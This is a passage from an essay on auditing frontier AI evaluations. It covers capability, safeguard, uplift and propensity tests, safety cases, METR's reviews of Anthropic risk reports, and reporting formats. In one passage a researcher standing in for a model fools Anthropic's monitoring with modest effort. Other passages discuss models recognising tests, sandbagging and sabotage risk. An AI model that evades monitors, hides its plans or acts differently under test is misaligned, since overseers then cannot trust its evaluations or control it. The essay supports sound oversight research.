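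OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test claims about behaviour. It notes that a harness that lets a model work longer may also change which kinds of misbehaviour evaluators need to look for. Until evaluators know more, an auditor could reasonably conclude that a model misbehaved in a certain share of runs in a described scenario, but not that it "does not hide its abilities". The report should give the full instructions, the results under several wordings, the signs of awareness in both good and bad runs, and how much of the model's reasoning the evaluator could read.

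### Separate procedures or different settings

The four kinds of test differ in several ways, but not every difference justifies a separate procedure.

| | Main sources of error | Can an auditor repeat it? | Expertise needed | What the report most needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Small budget, weak harness, cheating or faulty tasks | Usually, with access to the same model and tasks | Running AI agents, and the subject of the tasks | Harness, results at several budgets, review of transcripts |
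| Safeguard test | Attackers with less skill or time than real ones | Known attacks, yes; a new search may find different ones | Skilled attackers, and people who can judge whether an answer is harmful | Attackers' skill and effort, safeguards in use, retests after repairs |
| Human uplift trial | Too few people, unrealistic tasks, changing models or comparison groups | Rarely; the auditor checks the records | Trial design, statistics, research ethics and the practical task | Registered plan, participants, model versions, smallest detectable effect |
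| Propensity test | The model recognises the test, or the wording drives the result | Usually, but the same error may recur | Designing realistic scenarios and interpreting models' reasoning | Full instructions, several wordings, signs of awareness |

One procedure can cover two tests if the auditor only has to record different values for them, such as the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts or the budget. The same calculation also applies to 300 failed attacks and to 300 failed attempts at a capability task. If these rules were repeated in four texts, they could become inconsistent.

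The case for a separate procedure is strongest for human trials, because the auditor has to do different work. An auditor who is excellent at examining harnesses and transcripts may not know how to check whether researchers assigned people to groups properly or obtained their consent. Adding a field for the number of participants to the audit form would do little to make up for that missing expertise.

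Safeguard tests are similar to capability tests. In both, evaluators try to get the most out of a limited budget, and if they don't find a capability or break a safeguard, they may just not have tried hard enough. OpenAI's playbook covers both in one scheme for matching a test's setup to the claim it is meant to support. But a company normally repairs its safeguards after a successful attack, which changes what the auditor is judging, and the details of the attack have to stay secret. A short supplement on attackers, repairs and secrecy could probably cover what the rules for capability tests leave out.

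Propensity tests are the hardest to assign to either shared or specialised rules. Evaluators run them with much the same software as capability tests and read the same kinds of transcript, so both could share rules on running and recording tests. They need different rules on conclusions, because a model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. A supplement should therefore limit what auditors may conclude from good behaviour, and leave the choice of scenarios open while evaluators are still learning which ones models recognise as tests.

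## Whether a judgement about deployment risk can be audited like a test

The invented company now has a capability score, a report from the people who attacked its filters and the results of a trial with novices. It still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision depends partly on things nobody has tested, so an auditor has to check the company's reasoning as well as its results.

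### From threat model to decision

For the pathogen, the reasoning would go roughly as follows.

1. Threat model: the company describes who might cause harm and how. Here, a novice with a rented room and a few thousand dollars tries to culture a pathogen with the model's help. A state laboratory would be a different threat and would call for different evidence.
2. Capability evidence: the company estimates how much the model would help that person if nothing stopped it.
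3. Safeguards: it estimates how often that person would get past the filters before losing access.
4. Remaining risk: it combines these estimates with others that it cannot test, such as how many people will try.
5. Decision: it compares the remaining risk with a threshold, then releases the model, adds safeguards or holds the model back.

A safety case sets out this reasoning as a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The invented company's main claim might be that a public release with the filters on would cause less than one successful attack in a thousand years. Narrower claims would support it: the model adds little to a novice's chances of success, the filters stop most attempts, few people will try, and nobody will steal the weights. Each claim needs evidence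 or an openly stated assumption.

An auditor can repeat some of the tests behind the narrower claims, but repeating them won't reveal that a claim is missing. If the company forgot that its own employees could use a version without filters, testing more attacks on the public version would not expose the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum calls a check of the whole argument a "holistic review". Reviewers look for unstated assumptions, selective use of evidence and circular reasoning. The invented company's reasoning would be circular if it argued that weak filters are adequate because few people will attack them, and that few people will attack them because the filters are adequate. The Forum accepts that the outcome varies with the reviewer's expertise, and that documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they work in practice.

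### Two measurements and a guess

Suppose the company defines the remaining risk as the expected number of successful attacks per year that would not have happened without the model. It promises to release the model only if this number is below 0.001. To estimate the number, the company multiplies three quantities. Its tests are unusually good and measure two of the quantities to within a factor of two. The company has to estimate the third by judgement, and could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

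| Factor | Basis | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | Judgement | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | Safeguard test | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Added chance of success with the model's help | Human uplift trial | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | Product of the three | 0.0000005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |

The best estimate is a fifth of the limit, but the highest is 80 times the limit. The highest estimate exaggerates the uncertainty, because all three factors are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the ranges are independent 95% intervals and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of e^√(2(ln 2)² + (ln 100)²), or about 111, in either direction. With perfect tests, it would still be uncertain by a factor of 100. The guess accounts for about 96% of the variance on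 that scale, so the company could spend millions of dollars on larger trials and learn almost nothing more about the risk.

On the same assumptions, there is about a 25% chance that the true risk is over the limit. The average risk is about 0.0036, more than three times the limit, because the small chance of many attempts raises it. The company would pass if the limit applied to its best estimate and fail if it applied to the average. An auditor has to establish which one the company meant before looking at the figures.

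Two competent reviewers could accept every test result and still disagree about the risk. If one expects 0.1 serious attempts a year and the other expects one, the second reviewer's estimate is 0.002, twice the limit. Police records and the company's list of suspended accounts might narrow the gap, but they mostly describe people who had weaker models. Expert opinion may not help much either. A laboratory exercise should be easier to predict than a crime, yet the specialists and forecasters surveyed about Hong and colleagues' trial expected about five times as many people with AI to finish as did. The factors may also be linked, since the most determined people are probably also the best at getting past filters.

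### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. Nobody can safely test the higher threshold by letting people try to invent a weapon, so evaluators have to infer from related tasks whether a model has crossed it.

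Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Suppose a company believes that a score of 80 on its tests marks real danger, and sets a warning level at 65. If each new model gains five points, the company gets its warning about three releases early. If one model jumps from 62 to 82, it passes both levels at once.

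An auditor could therefore accept the conclusion about Mythos 5.2 and still refuse to endorse the tests as an early warning. Evidence about that model can support the conclusion, but endorsing the tests would require judging how quickly future models might improve.

### What METR saw and what it disputed

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest public equivalents to safety cases for frontier models. Under the third version of its safety policy, the company publishes one every three to six months, covering its threat models, evidence, safeguards and risk analysis. But it promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance structure, can request an outside review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done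 so for the August 2026 report.

METR has nonetheless published five reviews of these reports since October 2025. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), a practice report that put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and found the evidence clear and reasonably complete, and the reasoning mostly clear, with a few problems.

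METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, drew on the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

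The May review shows why an auditor should judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the work itself.

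The miscount was probably the least serious of these problems. If all 15 people in a hypothetical survey answer "no", the true share of people who would say "yes" could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Wrongly counting a sixteenth "no" lowers that limit to 17%. Correcting the count would not make up for asking too few people, or for asking them the wrong question.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor who gave a single verdict would have had to leave out either the weak argument or the reassuring evidence.

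Anthropic planned to revise the report after this criticism. METR published an updated review but recommended that people read the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. Publishing both is good practice, because someone who reads only the corrected version can't tell how reliable the company's reasoning was before an outsider checked it. In March, METR had also published reviews of two versions of the report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

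### When 1.97 is below two

The latest review concerned a threshold for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which the company makes two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, so it matters whether the company has already reached that point.

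In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

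METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a broader assessment published the same day, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that even METR's more precise estimate, based on benchmark scores alone, had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

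Whether 1.97 is under the limit depends on whether benchmark scores fairly measure "progress" and whether the threshold applies to a best estimate or to a plausible one, so rerunning the benchmarks would not settle it. If the policy required extra protection once there was, say, a 25% chance that the speed had reached two, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about the exact speed and still agreed on what to do.

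METR had unusually good access for this work. Over 11 weeks, it saw internal benchmark scores, data on training and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. But Anthropic could redact the results, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which depended on redacted material. It also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

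Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean that outsiders who didn't want to trust Anthropic's judgement now have to trust METR's.

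The terms have since improved for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish. An evaluator of biological risk could therefore have less freedom to disagree in public than one who studies automated research.

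### Borrowing from audits of forecasts

Auditors already examine claims about the future, such as a company's forecast of next year's profits. The international standard for this work, ISAE 3400, requires them to gather evidence on whether the company's assumptions are reasonable, whether it disclosed them and whether it calculated the forecast properly from them. They concentrate on the assumptions that affect the forecast most.

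The auditor then uses the negative wording of limited assurance to conclude on whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast. The auditor also gives a positive opinion on how the forecast was prepared, but no opinion on whether it will come true, and warns in the report that actual results are likely to differ.

A report on the invented company might therefore read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that 0.1 serious attempts a year is an unreasonable assumption. In our opinion, the company properly calculated the remaining risk from its stated assumptions." This wording draws the insurer's attention to the number that matters most, and nobody could reasonably take it as a promise that the model is safe.

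But "not unreasonable" is a weak test when an assumption could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If one company assumed 0.01 attempts a year and another assumed one, their risk estimates for the same model would differ a hundredfold, yet both might get clean reports. Auditors of AI risk should therefore require the company to show its result across the whole plausible range and identify the point at which it would exceed its limit. For the invented company, that point is 0.5 attempts a year if the tests are right. An insurer who has no idea whether the true number is 0.1 may still be able to judge whether it is below 0.5.

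Profit forecasts also get checked against actual profits, but a low estimate of attack risk is hard to check against actual attacks. If a model's true risk were 0.02 successful attacks a year, 20 times the invented limit, there would still be about an 82% chance of no successful attack in ten years. A company that badly underestimated the risk and an auditor that accepted its estimate could therefore both appear correct for a decade.

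ISAE 3400 better suits the parts of the judgement that are forecasts, such as the number of future attacks. Whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold is a question about the present, even if it is hard to answer, and an auditor should not be able to avoid it by treating it as a prediction.

METR also gave its own view of the risk, which ISAE 3400 would not allow. In May, an auditor following that standard could have reported that the assumptions were poorly supported, but not that the conclusion was probably right anyway. The insurer would want to know both. An audit report could include the reviewers' own estimate if it were clearly separate from the assurance conclusion, so that readers didn't mistake an informed opinion for a verified fact.

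### Whether general rules on judgement are enough

Someone who shares Brown's view could argue that ISAE 3000 already covers all this. Besides its rules on outside experts, it requires auditors to use professional judgement and document the reasons for their important decisions. Under similar rules, accountants sign off on figures that depend heavily on judgement, such as an insurer's reserves for claims that nobody has reported yet. ISAE 3000 also requires a subject that people can evaluate consistently against the criteria. If competent reviewers arrive at 0.0002 and 0.002, the auditor can decline to give assurance on the total and report only on the tests.

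A detailed procedure could also turn judgement into paperwork. A company might list 30 assumptions, get a tick for each and never ask whether it had missed the important one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, raises the more basic objection that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge both the risk and the investigators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. On this view, a procedure for auditing safety cases is premature. But the accord has already committed companies to hiring auditors, and requiring companies to state their claims precisely would help with the vagueness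 she describes.

The history of accounting standards favours a separate procedure. Accountants had general rules on judgement but still wrote ISAE 3400 for forecasts and ISA 540 for estimates in financial statements. The general rules also don't fully settle several matters raised in METR's reviews.

| Matter | What the accountants' general rules provide | What a procedure for deployment-risk judgements could add |
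|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A competent team that can use outside experts | For each threat model, people who understand the likely attackers and people experienced in finding faults in safety arguments |
| Dissent | The firm resolves differences of opinion before it signs the report | How many reviewers disagreed, and which assumption they disagreed about |
| Assumptions | Evidence that is sufficient and appropriate for the claim | A list of assumptions, a range for each, and the value at which the decision would change |
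| Expiry | The auditor considers events up to the date of the report | An end date, the events that would end the conclusion sooner, and somebody responsible for noticing them |

Reporting dissent matters more here than in most audits because reviewers can disagree without either side having made a mistake. If four of seven reviewers expect 0.1 serious attempts a year and three expect one, a report that the team "concluded that the risk is within the limit" would be accurate but misleading. METR's public account is better in this respect because, as Brinsa notes, it attributes the main finding on Anthropic's speed to most of the staff who worked on the assessment, not all of them.

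Naming an assumption is only useful if the company also works out what follows if it is false. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. An auditor should ask how much worse the risk rating would be in that case. thezvi complains in his post on the report that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A reviewer could check for this by listing every concession and finding where, if anywhere, it affects the rating.

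The same report shows why conclusions need expiry conditions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. An auditor who had relied on their description would have been wrong for most of a year. A rule that the conclusion lapses when a classifier stops working would not have helped unless somebody was regularly checking the classifiers.

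Some conditions depend on the models themselves. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. In its June progress report, METR (2026) still judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. That reasoning holds only while models have to write down such plans where a monitor can read them. If a later model can plan without writing the plan down, the conclusion should lapse, even if the monitors stay the same.

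Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to expire in this way, and they also call for new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. A fixed end date is necessary too, because nobody can list every relevant event in advance. If models now improve twice as fast as before, a conclusion that used to be valid for six months may now be valid for only three. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a review of one model at its release.

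A short procedure along these lines would let an auditor give reasonable assurance that the company followed its stated reasoning, and limited assurance on the assumptions that have enough evidence behind them. It would not give reviewers an estimate of how many attacks to expect. However many tests the invented company had run, an auditor could not honestly give reasonable assurance that its remaining risk is below 0.001.

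## Whether one report format can serve every evaluation

An auditor who follows a different procedure for each test still has to put the results into one report for the insurer. Suppose that report used the same form for every test, with one box for sample size. The invented company's boxes might show 200 quiz questions, 300 attacks on the filters and 200 people in the trial. The result from the attacks would look the best supported, even if all 300 were versions of the same ten ideas.

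The International Network's members discussed report formats in San Diego in December 2025. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities. They also agreed that reports should include technical detail but state the headline findings in terms non-specialists can understand. They thought templates were an effective way to make evaluations transparent, but could not agree on how flexible a template should be, because evaluations vary widely.

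The question is still open. AISI reports that several members had published posts on other open questions from San Diego by the time they met in Seoul in July, but none was about flexibility. In its guide to automated tests, completed that month, the International Network tells evaluators to report many things, such as intervals and the model's reasoning effort, but includes no template.

### A template for any audit

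Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card meant to work for any kind of evaluation. It is a checklist that an auditor can publish separately or build into a longer report. Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations of their work. To see how much evaluators already disclose, the researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each of the card's six features a score of 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a thorough account.

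| Feature | What the report should disclose | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
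| Review and communication | Independent review, a summary for non-specialists, and a way to report errors | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access or resources, and only three about integrity. Those three mostly described the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not the auditors' contracts. No report gave criteria for deciding when its results would be obsolete. Reporting also varied within a single company, with the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

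These gaps support a common template, because an insurer needs to know who paid the auditor regardless of which test the auditor ran. Existing rules do little to fill the gaps. The researchers examined 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, of which eight called for disclosure about integrity and two for disclosure about access.

The survey is limited because most of the reports were developers' own accounts of their models, and because the scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report could get full marks for the item on independent review by stating that it had none and justifying this.

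The card is also least specific about the method. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to the literature on each kind of evaluation for a full list of what to report, because the relevant details depend on the procedure. They note, for example, that the auditor's level of access can greatly change the findings of an adversarial test, and that benchmark scores need especially careful interpretation. So they intended the card for every audit but expected something more specialised to accompany it.

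### A common format for 635 benchmarks

Evaluators may also leave a template blank. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that people have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms. Their software instead collects published results and puts them into a common format automatically. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

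The software records which part of a benchmark each score comes from. For instance, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from one set of advanced problems within a smaller version of that benchmark. The software then checks each result for the settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of results. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the setting that controls randomness from 93.9%.

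Developers and outside evaluators had both reported on 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. For these pairings, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, and the typical one had roughly three of the 28 items of information that the researchers looked for.

Missing settings matter most when results conflict, but readers seldom have a second result to compare. In the study, 98.2% of the pairings had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

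Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. If two evaluators each tested a model with a true score of 70% on 100 randomly chosen questions, their results would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time. Some of the missing settings may also be recorded in papers or logs that the software did not collect. Even so, a reader relying on the public record often could not tell whether two scores differed because of chance or the setup.

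The format can also present the same record differently to different readers. A researcher sees a list of the missing settings, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is close to what the Network's members agreed on in San Diego. Interviewees liked the tool, and one said it saved a huge amount of time, but the researchers have not yet systematically studied how well it works for readers.

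All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and the basic list of settings was not enough even for these. The researchers added the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits for tests of agents, but every result on these tests lacked the plan and the limits. A human trial would need a different list, since a setting for randomness doesn't describe how researchers recruited novices. The study therefore shows that software can put results from hundreds of benchmarks into one format, but not that the format would suit an attack on filters or a human trial.

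### What a specialised standard adds

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, take the opposite approach. Their reporting standard covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria, which they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, charities and AI companies.

STREAM is designed to avoid vague questions. It requires a report to describe how the evaluator created the grading criteria and controlled their quality, whereas a general form might ask how the evaluator developed the test, which almost any answer would satisfy. If experts graded the answers, the report should state how often they agreed with one another. If a model graded them, the report should state whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of people or other models.

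An audit card also calls for the threat model and guidance on interpreting scores, but STREAM is much more exact about both. For the invented company's quiz about pathogens, it would require:

- the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that the quiz is meant to detect
- the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against that ability, and whether the evaluator chose them before the test
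- a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed, and whether they are typical
- the scores of human experts or novices, how the evaluator recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

The item on scores matters because a quiz can be better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can. On a common form with one box for "result" and one for "uncertainty", the evaluator would enter 62% and an interval, and the insurer would have to guess what the score meant.

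*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. For its best-reported benchmark, each company at least partly met the following share of the applicable criteria.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

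A company that combined the best practices from all the reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met the other seven. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

The omissions limited what readers could learn. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had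 taken a harder version of one test.

The sample is only three reports, all published before STREAM. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had also helped write the standard they were applying. Their overall impression is that reporting has since become more detailed, and the figures can't be used to predict how a report on GPT-6.2 Astra would score.

STREAM also has gaps that an audit card would fill. Its 28 criteria do not cover who paid the evaluator or when the result expires. STREAM measures only disclosure, so a thorough report on a badly designed quiz could meet every criterion.

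STREAM covers chemistry and biology, but its main limits concern evaluation methods rather than subjects. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively easy to extend it to cybersecurity benchmarks. They warn that, even in chemistry and biology, it is not sufficient for adversarial tests or human uplift studies, and that some of its criteria may not apply to them. This is some evidence that the specialised parts of a report should vary mainly by method and less by subject.

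Medical researchers already have separate reporting guidelines for different kinds of study. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes DECIDE-AI, which covers early tests of AI systems that support doctors' decisions, and TRIPOD-LLM, which covers language models that make clinical predictions. The paper proposes another guideline, VERSIO-AI, for tests of ready-made models. It would be used on its own only where no existing guideline covers the evaluation.

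### What a report should leave out

A format that required everyone to publish everything would be dangerous. But in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain why they ran a test, how they measured the result, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and what interests they have in it. If a model graded the answers, they should also report that model's version and instructions.

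The institute makes exceptions for dangerous test questions, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that later models might learn from, but these are among the details most useful to someone trying to repeat the test. The table shows how the advice from the institute and from McCaslin and colleagues applies to the invented company.

| Detail | How it helps another evaluator | Risk of publishing it | What the public version could contain |
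|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pathogens | They can repeat the quiz | It could teach someone a dangerous step | How experts wrote and checked the questions, and a redacted example |
| Prompts that defeated the filters | They can check whether a repair worked | Criminals could use them | The attackers' skill and effort, and a general description of what they achieved |
| Harmless but private test questions | They can check the score and look for faulty questions | Developers might train models on them | One example, and the score on the private questions |
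| Harness and settings | They can see whether the model performed at its best | It might help attackers or competitors | As much as is safe, with an outsider's statement about the rest |

The institute suggests keeping some questions private, because a much better score on the published ones may indicate contamination. This check needs a lot of private questions. Suppose the company's evaluator published 150 questions and kept 50 equally difficult ones private. If the model scored about 80% on the published set, its score on the private set would have to be roughly 14 points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation. The institute thinks evaluators may need to withhold a large proportion of a test, but the right amount is still debated.

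Different readers can also receive different versions. The institute distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. The insurer does not fit neatly into any of these groups. It needs more than a public summary to set a price, but it does not need a working attack. It could read most of the full report, excluding the prompts, under a confidentiality agreement.

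McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show any details that have to stay secret to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. An auditor could fill this role. The statement should specify what the auditor checked, because "we reviewed the elicitation" could mean reading a one-page description or rerunning the test with a stronger harness. It should also give the reason for each omission, because readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it protects the public from a pathogen or the company from its competitors, and the first is a much better reason.

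The public and full versions of a report must reach the same conclusions. Anthropic's public and private reports in August reached different conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An auditor should compare the two versions before signing, and refuse to sign a public version that omits a reservation found in the full one.

### A shared front section with annexes

A report for the invented company could begin with a few pages in a fixed format, followed by an annex for each method. The front section would contain:

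- the company's claim, the criteria, and a separate conclusion and level of assurance for each part of the claim
- who did the work, who chose and paid them, and whether the company could block publication
- the auditors' access, time and resources
- the exact version of the model and the state of its safeguards
- one plain sentence on each test, with its most important reservation
- what the public version omits, why, and whether any conclusion depends on it
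- the date or events that would end the conclusions.

For the trial, the plain sentence might be "Novices with the model did three percentage points better, but the trial was too small to rule out a gain of 16 points." A standard box marked "significant difference: no" would be shorter but would mislead the insurer.

Each annex would hold the details its method requires, such as token budgets for a capability test or the registered plan for a human trial. An annex on a safeguard test would also list the successful attacks in a confidential part. All the annexes could share some headings with different contents, such as STREAM's question about which results would have changed the conclusion. For the quiz the answer is a score, for the trial it is an interval that extends past the company's limit, and for the filters it may be a single successful attack.

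The existing templates support this arrangement, but only indirectly. Staufer and colleagues designed a form for all audits and left the methods to other texts, while McCaslin and colleagues started with one method and found that their criteria would not be enough for other methods. Nobody appears to have tested whether an insurer makes better decisions with such a report than with a single form. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of underwriters the same audit in different formats and asking which parts of the claim the audit supports.

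The most obvious objection is length. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time that small evaluators may not have, and a NIST draft on documenting AI lists trade-offs between making documents informative and keeping them comprehensible and up to date. STREAM suggests that the burden is manageable. Its reporting template is three pages long, and it found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Software could fill in settings and model versions from the test logs, as Reuel and colleagues' tool does from published results. The extra writing would be a small part of an audit that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

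The other danger is that people will write reports to satisfy the form. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and wants templates to stay flexible. A standard could make the front section compulsory and let evaluators revise the annexes as their methods change. An auditor using a method too new to have an annex would still have to justify the method, state its assumptions and describe its limits, as on an audit card.

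## Whether separate procedures leave gaps between them

The main objection to specialised procedures is that a company could pass every narrow audit even though none of them tested for a serious risk. A report with an annex for each method covers only the risks that those methods are designed to detect.

Suppose two auditors check the invented company's claim about the power company's control network, and both follow their procedures correctly. The capability auditor switches the filters off and finds that the model does much better on cyber tasks in a harness built for it than in a plain one. The safeguard auditor spends a month attacking the filters through the ordinary chat window and can't get past them. Nobody checks whether the filters work in the stronger harness, where the model carries out a job as hundreds of small commands. Both reports are accurate, but an insurer who read them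 together would probably conclude that the filters guard against the ability the capability auditor found. Brundage and colleagues would call this an abstraction error.

With three harnesses, filters on or off, internet access on or off, and a public and an internal version of the model, there are 24 possible setups. The auditors examined three. Testing all 24 is unnecessary, but someone has to decide which of the other 21 matter.

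The company can also choose which audits to buy. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a serious fault in each of ten areas and knows where its faults are. Suppose also that an auditor finds every fault in the areas it examines.

| Areas examined | Chance of a clean report | Chance that a company with a clean report has a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Six, chosen by the company | 99.8% | 65% |
| Six, chosen at random | 53% | 34% |
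| All ten | 35% | 0% |

Without any audit, the insurer would put the chance of a serious fault at 65%, so it learns almost nothing from a clean report on areas the company chose. Real companies know less about their own weaknesses than this example assumes, so the effect is smaller, but they usually know more than the insurer.

### What a clean SOC 2 report covers

American companies that sell online services already commission audits of this kind, which produce SOC 2 reports on their controls. The company decides much of the scope. The AICPA's criteria for these reports have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Almost every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The company also describes the system under examination and designs its own controls. The accountant then judges whether those controls meet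 the criteria in light of the company's objectives. The AICPA lists "points of focus", examples of what a control might address, but neither the company nor the accountant has to assess each one.

Two AI companies can therefore hold clean SOC 2 reports even though their accountants tested different controls. One company's report might cover the servers that store its model's weights, and its accountant might check whether two employees approved each request to copy the weights. The other's might cover only its customer website, with its accountant checking whether the company disabled former employees' passwords. Both companies could truthfully tell the insurer that they have a clean SOC 2 report on security.

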